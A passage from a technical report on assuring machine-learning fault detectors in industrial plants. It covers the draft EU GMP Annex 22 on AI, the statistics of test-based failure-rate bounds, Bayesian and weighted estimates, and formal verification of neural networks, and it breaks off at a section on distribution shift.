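The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked the regulators to allow critical uses of models that learn during use, models with probabilistic outputs and large language models, provided that manufacturers evaluate them rigorously. It objected to dividing uses into critical and non-critical, because risk is a matter of degree, and pointed out that the draft never defines "direct impact". It suggested building on an existing international guide that sorts models into three levels by their effect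 on product quality.

ISPE accepted the principle of keeping test data separate but wanted to remove most of the detailed instructions for doing so. This request is less convincing, since leakage between training and test data is common even in published research on bearing faults. Opinion within ISPE also varies, and according to an article on its website, generative AI is unsuitable for making critical production decisions.

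Klimas objects to requiring identical outputs because trained people do not always reach the same decision from the same information. He proposes qualifying AI the way manufacturers qualify inspectors, by testing it on difficult examples, repeating the test periodically and stepping in when performance declines. He accepts that AI can fail more abruptly than people and across a whole system at once, and that some decisions, such as the irreversible release of a high-impact batch, may have to stay off limits to AI.

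The objection has some merit, because engineers can measure random variation by repeating a test, and a system with small random errors may be safer than one with a fixed blind spot. The Thinking Machines experiment also weakens the draft's reasoning about language models, because a frozen language model can give identical answers if the software fixes the order of its calculations. If such models are unsuitable for critical uses, it must be for another reason, such as their tendency to invent information.

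If a model always gives the same output for the same input, an investigator can reproduce a decision months later, and testers need to run each example only once. When the output varies, an example that passes once may fail the next time, so testers need many more runs to reach the same level of confidence.

The industry federation IFPMA also calls the draft annex very prescriptive and restrictive. Its *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026) warns that the annex would be regulation, not just guidance, and that other countries could adopt it through PIC/S. But IFPMA also reports that most current manufacturing applications use "locked" algorithms, so the ban on learning during use would affect future plans more than existing systems.

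### The 2026 workshop and the current status

EMA held a workshop on whether a risk-based approach could replace the outright exclusions. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page describes an open session for experts on 30 June 2026 and a closed session on 1 July for the group drafting the annex. Experts received questions on six topics, including how to validate a model that changes, how reliably safeguards can catch invented data, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of safeguards. The agency planned to report on the experts' contributions.

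EMA had invited academics, other regulators and industry experts, but the speakers listed for all six topics in its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) represented industry or professional associations. These groups had largely been the ones asking for looser rules.

In Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's working group of inspectors, explained that the drafters had to decide whether the rules could depend on how a model affects product quality and patient safety, and on how well manufacturers can reduce the risks, rather than on whether the model is deterministic. A manufacturer might then be able to use a model with variable output in a critical task, but would have to show that the variation is small enough to be safe.

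The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared. In February, EMA expected to publish the final document by the end of the year, but the milestone for the last quarter of 2026 in its *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) is to give the Commission a final text, so publication could come later. Until then, a manufacturer planning a critical use has good reason to choose a frozen model with repeatable outputs, since the draft already allows it and the proposed changes would only add options.

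## How many tests a claimed failure rate needs

Even a fair test of a repeatable network covers only a sample of the faults that will occur in use. If the network detects every fault in the sample, it may be perfect, or the sample may have been too small to include a fault it would miss. The number of faults tested therefore limits how low a failure rate the plant can claim, provided that the team counts them correctly.

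### Why accuracy hides missed faults

Accuracy is the share of windows that a network classifies correctly. If each of the fleet's eight faults a year takes a week to develop, about 80,000 of the 21 million yearly windows come from failing bearings. A program that always reports "healthy" would be 99.6% accurate.

Vieira and colleagues give a formula that explains this:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − π) × FPR − π × FNR

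Here π is the share of windows that are faulty, FPR is the share of healthy windows that the network flags as faulty, and FNR is the share of faulty windows that it misses. With π = 0.004, missing every fault lowers accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

A useful detector can have lower accuracy than a program that never raises an alarm. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) tested a network on simulated jet engines. In one dataset, 0.8% of the windows were anomalous. The network flagged 98.1% of the anomalous windows and 3.4% of the healthy ones, so its accuracy was about 96.6%. A program that never raised an alarm would have been 99.2% accurate. The network's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was only 0.196 because healthy windows were so much more common. On the fans, the same false alarm rate would mean nearly 2,000 false alarms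 a day.

### Missed episodes, false alarms and time to detection

A safety engineer needs to know how many fault episodes the network missed, how many false alarms it raised per machine-day and how quickly it detected each fault.

For the fans, an episode is missed if no alarm comes early enough to stop the fan before the bearing fails. Other systems need different definitions. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) counts a failure as detected only if the alarm stays on continuously until the failure. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) requires only that a measure of persistent abnormality cross its threshold at some point in the test period. The second, looser rule suits the fans because one alarm stops the machine.

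Counting detected episodes can be misleading if the report leaves out false alarms. Point adjustment, a common scoring method, treats every window of a fault as detected if the network flagged at least one of them. Suppose a program flags one fan window in 1,000 at random. A week-long fault has about 10,000 windows, so it would almost certainly flag at least one and be credited with all of them. It would also flag about 21,000 healthy windows a year, but because it would be credited with 80,000 faulty windows, its precision would be 79%. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of faulty windows found, would be 0.88 out of 1.

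Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested newer scoring methods meant to solve this problem. A single random detector did not score very high on any of them. When Lyu generated several random detectors and reported the best, some of the newer scores rose steeply, while those based on precision and recall stayed low on nearly all the data. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions a supplier tried.

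A false-alarm rate is easier to interpret per machine-day than as a percentage of windows. The fans' limit of one false stop per fan per year is about 0.0027 false stops per machine-day. An alarm that lasts ten windows counts once, because it stops the fan once.

Time to detection matters because a late alarm can be as harmful as none. The team can measure it as lead time, the time from the alarm to the failure or repair. A mean lead time of three days can hide an alarm that came a minute too late. Leaving missed faults out of the mean also favours a network that detects only the easy ones. The district-heating study avoids this by giving undetected faults an earliness score of zero. For the fans, the report should list the shortest lead times individually.

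### The bound for tests without a failure

Suppose a network misses each fault episode with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it detects n faults in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a network with that failure probability would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. Conversely, n tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

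The target failure probability for the fan stop is 0.005, which follows from the risk the plant tolerates. By the exact formula, demonstrating this takes 598 episodes without a miss. At eight episodes a year, the fleet would take about 75 years to produce them.

| Failure probability to rule out | Episodes without a miss, 95% confidence | Time for 40 fans | Episodes without a miss, 99% confidence |
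|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 3.6 years | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 37 years | 459 |
| 0.005 | 598 | 75 years | 919 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 374 years | 4,603 |

The plant could meet the first row in under four years. That would support a failure probability below 0.1, the strongest claim IEC 61511 allows for a protective layer in a plant's ordinary control system. If the team tests only the network, using stored recordings, it must also allow for failures of the sensor, controller and switch. The network's share of the target is then 0.004, and supporting that figure takes 748 episodes.

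A single miss raises the requirement considerably. The condition is then that a network with p = 0.005 would have no more than one miss at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This gives 947 episodes, or about 118 years. The team has to choose the rule in advance. If it plans for 598 episodes and extends the test to 947 only after a miss, a network with p = 0.005 has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises to about 7.6%.

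A network that meets the target can also fail the test. One with a true failure probability of 0.001, a fifth of the target, has only a 55% chance of getting through 598 episodes without a miss.

After a miss, the developers will probably want to retrain the network and restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. For the fans, which method requires more episodes depends on when the miss occurs. Restarting the count requires 598 more episodes. Keeping it requires 847 more after a miss in episode 100, but only 447 more after a miss in episode 500. The plant should require the larger of the two numbers, because retraining can also make a network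 worse.

### Conditions that the formula assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe developers who want to "put in the numbers" from past operation and conclude that their software is good enough for a given SIL. This usually fails because the formula's conditions do not hold. Each test must be an independent trial with the same probability of failure, test inputs must have exactly the same distribution as inputs in future use, and the testers must notice every failure.

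The last condition is hard to meet for the fans if technicians open bearings only after an alarm. If they notice half the missed faults, the team needs 1,197 episodes without a recorded miss instead of 598.

Ladkin and Littlewood also warn of influences that nobody suspects. In one assessment, the developers had deliberately avoided GPS and were sure their software did not depend on it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of faultless operation with a good GPS signal would not have revealed this dependence.

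### 10,000 windows from 12 bearings

The bound is easy to misuse when one machine yields many recordings. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 windows from faulty bearings. The shortcut gives 3/10,000, so the failure rate appears to be below 0.03%. But if the windows come from only 12 bearings, and the network either recognises a bearing's fault in all its windows or misses it in all of them, the test contains only 12 independent trials. The bound for a new bearing is then

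1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

or 22%, more than 700 times higher.

Most real data lie between these extremes. Statisticians describe the resemblance within a group by a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the windows are independent and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With m windows from each bearing, n windows carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 833 windows per bearing and a correlation of just 0.1, the 10,000 windows are worth about 119, and the bound is about 2.5%. A test without a single miss cannot show what the correlation is, because there are no failures to compare. Unless other evidence is available, the safe choice is to count bearings.

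The same difficulty can arise in tests of other AI systems. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 cases in which language models, after repeated correction, produced engineering models that met a set of formal rules. Because there were no failures, it puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but only for cases from the same mixture of four language models. If each prompt went to all four, there were only 151 different prompts. If the four language models also tend to fail on the same prompts, the bound would be closer to 2%.

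The network can also miss separate episodes for the same reason, such as difficulty detecting one type of fault. If cage faults make up a tenth of the fans' 598 episodes, the test includes about 60 of them. Detecting all 60 shows only that the network misses fewer than about 5% of cage faults.

### The case against testing for very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined systems with far stricter targets, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for aircraft. They considered an observer with no prior knowledge of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If its failure rate is constant, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

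t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for ten years without failure has an even chance of running another ten without failure. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the program would first have to be observed running that long without one.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that a single test system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

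Finding and repairing faults does not remove the problem, because the faults that cause errors most often tend to appear first. Each later repair therefore brings less improvement, and the fault takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

The fan target of 0.005 is much less demanding than these, and testing could reach it if enough faults were available. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli also found that testing is much quicker for systems that rarely receive an input, provided that each test is short. The fan network fits this description, since a computer could process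 598 recorded episodes in a few days at most, but getting 598 real faults is the main difficulty.

Failure rates are harder to demonstrate for systems that run continuously. A factory would need three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a person detector has fewer than one such failure in a million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2. That would take one robot about 340 years, or 100 robots more than three years.

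Peleska, Brüning and colleagues calculated a much lower figure in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). They proposed a statistical test for the remaining error probability of an obstacle-detection network on driverless freight trains, then modelled three detection units, each with two channels, that have to agree. The calculated rate of dangerous failures was below one per ten million hours for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. This figure depends on the channels failing independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately developed programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version, as fog could be for all three networks.

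### Deliberately damaged parts

A plant that cannot wait 75 years for 598 natural faults could deliberately damage 598 bearings and record each one in a fan, which would be a large but possible programme of work. The test needs separate bearings because 598 recordings from 12 damaged bearings would not be independent. It also assumes that the network misses natural damage no more often than artificial damage, which is doubtful because the two differ in shape and growth.

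The results are more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating a failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which is meant to find faults to repair, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. Debug testing is deliberately weighted towards difficult cases, so its failure count is a poor guide to the failure rate in normal operation. In Zhao's example, removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

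If the network misses a damaged bearing, the team learns something valuable whatever the failure rate. If it detects all 598, the bound of 0.005 applies only to bearings damaged in that way, and the team needs separate evidence to extend it to natural wear.

### Simulation

Simulation can produce thousands of faults, but it adds the assumption that the network fails as often on simulated faults as on real ones. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose checking this assumption for self-driving cars by comparing failure rates in a real and a simulated sample.

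In an illustrative example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator must match the real rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, but these results give only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. After the engineers improve the simulator, it gives 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and meets the 95% requirement. A further 50,000 runs then narrow the estimated near-miss rate to between 2.7% and 3.0%.

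That narrow range applies only to the simulator, and the real rate could still differ by around two percentage points, four times the fans' target of 0.5%. The comparison is even weaker when failures are rare. If the fan network detected all 24 real faults from three years and every simulated fault, the two samples would agree perfectly, but the 24 real faults would only rule out a failure probability above about 12%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small real sample will usually contain no failures, so an inaccurate simulator could pass the comparison. They therefore also want evidence about the simulator's physics and development.

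### Pooling fleets

Twenty plants with 40 fans each would have about 160 faults a year, so together they could collect 598 real faults in less than four years. The network could run in shadow mode, recording its decisions while the existing protection continues to control the fans.

Pooling assumes that the network has the same failure probability at every plant, or at least that the mixture of plants represents the one where it will be used. All the plants also have to run the same frozen model, with the same sensors and threshold. If the supplier releases a new version every year, each version will be in service for at most about 160 faults, enough for a bound of just under 2%.

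Even a large collection of operating data may contain few faults. *CARE to Compare* (2024) published 89 years of data from 36 wind turbines at three wind farms, with 44 labelled periods leading up to faults. If a detector recognised all 44, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would still be 6.6%.

### Prior evidence

Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution for the failure rate, called the prior, and update it with test results. The prior can represent evidence from other sources, such as an earlier version of the network or tests on similar machines.

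Priors meant to contain little information can require very different numbers of tests. If every failure probability between 0 and 1 is considered equally likely beforehand, it takes 597 episodes without a miss to be 95% sure that p is below 0.005, one fewer than before. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and requires only about 380. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no failures have occurred, and recommend using the real information available instead.

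Suppose an earlier version of the fan network detected 300 faults without a miss at other plants. If the team gives these results full weight, it needs to test only about 300 more faults. This assumes that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one and that the other plants are comparable. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which an observer wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but tests for only 1,000 hours. The observer needs nearly that much confidence before the test begins, so the test adds very little.

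In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example a 90% chance that p is below 0.01, and the method calculates the least favourable result consistent with that statement. This prevents an optimistic guess from affecting the result unnoticed, but the statement can be too vague to be useful. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* finds that, after at least one failure, a prior with too few constraints leaves the confidence at zero however many successes the software has.

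### Weighting tests by how often conditions occur

If the test contains conditions in different proportions from normal use, the team can correct the result by weighting. The overall failure probability is

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of faults that occur in condition i and pᵢ is the failure probability in that condition. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% with the numbers reversed. With the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about four to three, it is 90.7%.

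This also assumes that the team knows how often each condition occurs and that the failure rate is about the same throughout each condition. Wiesbrock admits that dividing the conditions finely enough to guarantee a uniform rate within each is hardly possible in practice, but argues that an approximate model is better than none.

Weighting does not reduce the number of tests needed when there are no failures. Suppose the team tests 299 outer-ring faults and 299 cage faults without a miss. The network could still miss 1% of outer-ring faults, which make up 90% of faults in use, so the overall bound is about 0.9%. If the 598 tests had followed the proportions found in use, the bound would be 0.5%. Testing more cage faults gives better information about cage faults but a weaker overall bound.

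In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided the input space much more finely, into small cells. They estimated how reliably a network classifies inputs within each cell and weighted each estimate by how often inputs fall in that cell. They demonstrated the method on simplified cases. A vibration window with 2,048 readings would produce far too many cells to examine, so the team would first have to reduce it to a few measurements and show that these keep all the relevant information.

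*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) combined weighting with Bayesian updating. It tested an image network on road scenes and estimated the detection rate separately for each combination of weather and time of day. Overall, the network found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, and the estimated detection rate was 25%. Changing the prior from pessimistic to optimistic moved that estimate from 22% to 28%, while the estimate for clear days, based on 4,242 people, hardly changed.

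Weighting the separate estimates gave the same overall detection rate as pooling all the data, but about 21 times as much uncertainty by the team's measure. Even this may understate the uncertainty, because the calculation treats each person as an independent trial, although people in the same picture share the same fog. Because there are so few observations in those conditions, Herd and colleagues recommend restricting use there or collecting more data. Cage faults on the fans would need the same treatment, since the fleet produces fewer than one a year.

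## What can be proved about a network mathematically

A test checks one recording at a time. Even if the fan network detected 598 faults in a row, it could still miss a fault whose recording differs slightly from one of those 598. Formal verification covers a whole set of inputs. An engineer defines the set and a property that the output must have for every input in it. A program then tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output lacks the property. The program may run out of time before doing either.

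### Robustness and monotonicity

Local robustness means that no change smaller than a tolerance ε alters the verdict on a given input. For a recorded window x₀, the property is

verdict(x) = verdict(x₀) whenever |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| < ε for every reading i

Suppose x₀ comes from a failing bearing and the fan stops when the score exceeds 0.5. The program then has to show that every window in the set scores above 0.5.

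Monotonicity applies to networks that predict remaining life. It means that more wear never raises the prediction. If w measures wear, L(w) is the predicted life and all other inputs stay the same, the property is

L(w₂) ≤ L(w₁) whenever w₂ ≥ w₁

### A proof by hand

Consider a network with one input and two units:

y = 1 − relu(2x − 1) − relu(1 − 2x)

The function relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The task is to prove that y stays above 0.7 for every x from 0.4 to 0.6. Testing x at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 gives 0.8, 1 and 0.8, all above 0.7, but these tests don't cover the values in between.

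Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 0.2. The second unit has the same output range. The lower bound on y is therefore 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the upper bound is 1. Since 0.6 is below 0.7, interval arithmetic does not prove the property here.

In fact, y never gets as low as 0.6. That would require both units to output 0.2 at once, but the first does so only at x = 0.6 and the second only at x = 0.4. Interval arithmetic does not account for this because it treats the two units separately.

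Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem. In the lower half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first unit outputs 0. The second still outputs between 0 and 0.2, which puts y between 0.8 and 1. In the upper half, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs between 0 and 0.2, so y is again between 0.8 and 1. This proves the property, since y is at least 0.8 over the whole range.

Another way is to bound each unit with a straight line instead of a fixed number. Between 0.4 and 0.6,

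relu(2x − 1) ≤ x − 0.4

relu(1 − 2x) ≤ 0.6 − x

Adding the two bounds cancels x and leaves 0.2. This gives y ≥ 0.8 without any splitting, because the lines preserve both units' dependence on x.

### Incomplete and complete methods

Interval arithmetic without splitting is an incomplete method, which means it can fail to settle a question. It can't prove that y stays above 0.7, which is true, or that y stays above 0.85, which is false because y = 0.8 at x = 0.4. A complete method keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, however long that takes.

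Either kind of method should be sound, meaning that it never "proves" a false property, but not all tools are. SobolBox, an entrant in the annual VNN-COMP competition for verification programs, estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimisation. Its developer describes the resulting "proofs" as high-confidence but unsound, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

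Complete methods become slow because they may have to split a unit into two cases whenever its input could be either positive or negative. With 30 such units there are up to 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. Splitting the inputs instead is no better for a vibration window, since halving the range of each of 2,048 readings gives 2²⁰⁴⁸ boxes.

Depth makes this worse, because each layer starts from the loose ranges of the layer before. In the example, interval arithmetic gave a range twice as wide as the true one. If each of ten layers doubled the width in the same way, the final range would be 1,024 times as wide as the true one.

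No verification method is likely to be fast for every network. One VNN-COMP benchmark encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, as verification questions about networks with a single hidden layer. A method that could verify all such networks quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Many practical verification problems are easier than the worst case. The best tools use linear bounds to settle most units and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. ACAS Xu, a well-known benchmark, uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and five inputs. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

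### The bearing-life study

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tried formal verification on a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, reports that formal methods can support several of the agency's certification objectives for machine learning.

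The team checked stability, robustness and monotonicity, terms that have particular meanings in aviation. In the Collins presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) defines stability as the response to small disturbances around training points, which is close to local robustness as defined above. Cofer uses "robustness" to refer to inputs near the edge of the operating domain.

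Ideally, the properties would hold for every possible input. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each of these global properties with local ones around the points in their test dataset, so that an existing verification tool could handle them efficiently. They also combined abstract interpretation with simulation-based falsification. Abstract interpretation calculates a range that is certain to contain the output, as interval arithmetic does, while simulation-based falsification runs the network on many inputs to look for a counterexample.

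The weak point is inferring the global property from local results. Kirov and colleagues left the question of how closely the local results approximate it to future work. For raw vibration data, the sets around test points are tiny. If each of 2,048 readings can range from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the set around one window covers 10⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶ of the input space. A recording from a new bearing is very unlikely to fall inside a verified set, even though most of the input space is noise that no fan would produce. This also limits the use of verified regions as guards while a network is running, which the University of York's *Verification of the learned model* suggests.

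Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, turned the bearing problem into a public test for verification tools. The version used in VNN-COMP has three networks with about 60,000 to 262,000 weights and 400 to 800 inputs. It includes three kinds of property:

| Property | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|
| Robustness | The estimate stays within limits when 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40% |
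| Monotonicity | The estimate moves in the right direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20% |
| If-then | The estimate lies in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges |

In 2026, seven tools each solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The time limits added up to six hours, so each tool averaged less than six minutes per problem. Verifying a bearing-life network of this size is therefore no longer a serious computing problem, at least for local properties.

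The networks violated more than a quarter of the properties, but this does not necessarily make them dangerous. An engineer would have to judge for each counterexample whether, for instance, 16 inputs could really be wrong by 40% at once.

Counterexamples can be very useful when they involve realistic situations. Cofer describes an analysis of a collision-avoidance network using a tool called Marabou. The tool found that the aircraft always turned away from another aircraft that was dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance.

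EASA concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. Cofer considers the most critical aviation uses feasible only for simple networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, and regards camera images as too complex.

### Results of the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 tools, and its main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for a counterexample and then tries bounds without splitting the problem, solved 1,551 (46%).

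Eight teams had taken part the year before, with 16 benchmarks in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The problems change from year to year, so the totals are a poor measure of progress.

The winner's results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
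|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Bearing life (Collins) | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small images (CORA) | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Images in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

Size is only part of the explanation. The CORA benchmark has short time limits, and the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes pictures that a simple method could verify.

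Another benchmark uses image networks trained to be robust. Its creator first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% of the problems remained unsolved overall, and 14% remained unsolved for one network.

Training for a larger tolerance can also reduce accuracy. One network, trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, classified 83.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that the network stayed correct under all such changes for 66.0% of the pictures. For a network of the same design trained for 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Requiring a large provable tolerance might therefore leave a plant with a fan-monitoring network that misses more faults.

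Verification tools can have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues list 94 results from the NeuralSAT tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a result of "proved" is much harder to check. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce checkable proofs. Until then, a plant could run two independently developed tools and investigate every disagreement.

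### Proofs or realistic stress tests?

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 sets out how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods. A white paper from Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing research, also treats formal proof as central. Windmann and colleagues, who proposed the Industrial AI Robustness Card, argue that formal worst-case guarantees do not suit most industrial models. They point out that the tiny, calculated input changes used to fool networks rarely occur in practice, and that a formal guarantee often does not show which real disturbances a model can tolerate. They prefer stress tests, which expose the model to realistic sensor faults and operating conditions.

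The fans show why the objection is reasonable. Suppose the network is provably robust for ε = 0.01, and a vibration signal has peaks of 4. A sensor that reads 5% too high shifts those peaks by 0.2, which is 20 times the tolerance, so the proof does not cover this common fault. Raising ε to 0.2 would not help much, because the set would then include every pattern of changes up to that size. Some of those patterns could make a healthy bearing look like a damaged one, so the network would probably not be robust to all of them, and perhaps it should not be.

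A better solution is to define the set by the disturbance. If the sensor multiplies every reading by the same factor g, the engineer can ask for a proof covering all windows g·x₀ with g between 0.9 and 1.1. Only g varies, so the program can split its range into thousands of pieces if necessary. The proof would cover every value in the range, whereas a stress test might try only 0.90, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.10.

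This works only if a few numbers can describe the disturbance, and even then the tools may handle only small disturbances. In a VNN-COMP benchmark about indoor robots, the pixel ranges come from camera movements that can be as small as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, much smaller than the movement caused by someone knocking a factory camera.

The choice therefore depends largely on the model. A soft sensor with five inputs is a good candidate for proof over its whole operating domain, since dividing each input's range into 20 parts gives only 3.2 million boxes. For raw vibration or images, stress tests give more relevant evidence, and proofs can add to it for simple disturbances such as a wrong sensor gain. Windmann and colleagues do not consider their card sufficient for high-risk systems and want it to be part of a wider risk management process. EASA (2023) lists empirical, statistical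 and formal methods as approaches to robustness.

### Does the property capture the hazard?

A network that predicted 100 days of remaining life for every bearing would satisfy both robustness and monotonicity but would be useless. Local robustness can even make a network worse, because one that misses a recorded fault and is robust around that recording also misses every similar fault.

Monotonicity has a further problem, because no sensor on the fans measures wear directly and the engineer has to use a substitute, such as the overall vibration level. When a fan slows down, its vibration can fall while the damage continues to grow. A network could then predict a longer life for a bearing that is getting worse, without violating the property the engineer proved.

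This difficulty remains even when a model is designed to suit formal proof. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes a jet-engine model with 13 inputs and 333 rules, simple enough for a program to analyse without approximation, although the researchers have not yet run such an analysis. One of the model's properties depends on its own damage estimate, so, as the paper acknowledges, the property does not cover a failure that the model does not register.

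If-then properties can relate more directly to the hazard. For the fans, an example is that the network always raises an alarm when vibration exceeds 7 millimetres per second. But a fixed rule running beside the network could guarantee the same thing without a proof, and the network's main purpose is to detect faults that such a rule would miss. Nobody can write a complete property for those faults, for the same reason that nobody can write a complete specification. A proof therefore doesn't reduce the 598 fault episodes needed to support the fans' target failure rate.

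### Does the deployed network match the proved one?

Many proof methods assume exact arithmetic, but a plant controller rounds its numbers and may use compressed weights. Cofer lists a separate step for showing that the implemented model keeps the properties of the trained one.

Earlier VNN-COMP rules accepted counterexamples that satisfied the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the organisers have checked each counterexample with a fixed version of the software. They still accept small rounding differences in the output, but no longer use such borderline cases to reject another tool's proof.

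For the fans, the simplest protection is a margin between the proved minimum score and the alarm threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a tool proves that every window in a set around a recorded fault scores at least 0.52. If compressing the network shifts scores by at most 0.005, every window in the set still triggers the alarm, but with a proved minimum of 0.503, some might not. The 0.005 limit has to hold for every window in the set, however, and comparing the original and compressed networks on stored recordings shows only the largest difference among those recordings.

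It is safer to verify the compressed network itself, using a tool that accounts for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for it when run on an ordinary processor. The team also has to repeat the proof whenever it retrains the network. This is much easier than repeating a test on real faults, because the team can recheck the same properties without waiting for another bearing to fail.

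## How distribution shift weakens test results, and how to test for it and detect it

A plant can test its fan-monitoring network thoroughly and still see the network's error rate change the next year, even if the model is frozen. The fans or their sensor readings may change because a technician refits a sensor, the buyer changes bearing supplier, or a cold winter thickens the grease.

### Three kinds of change

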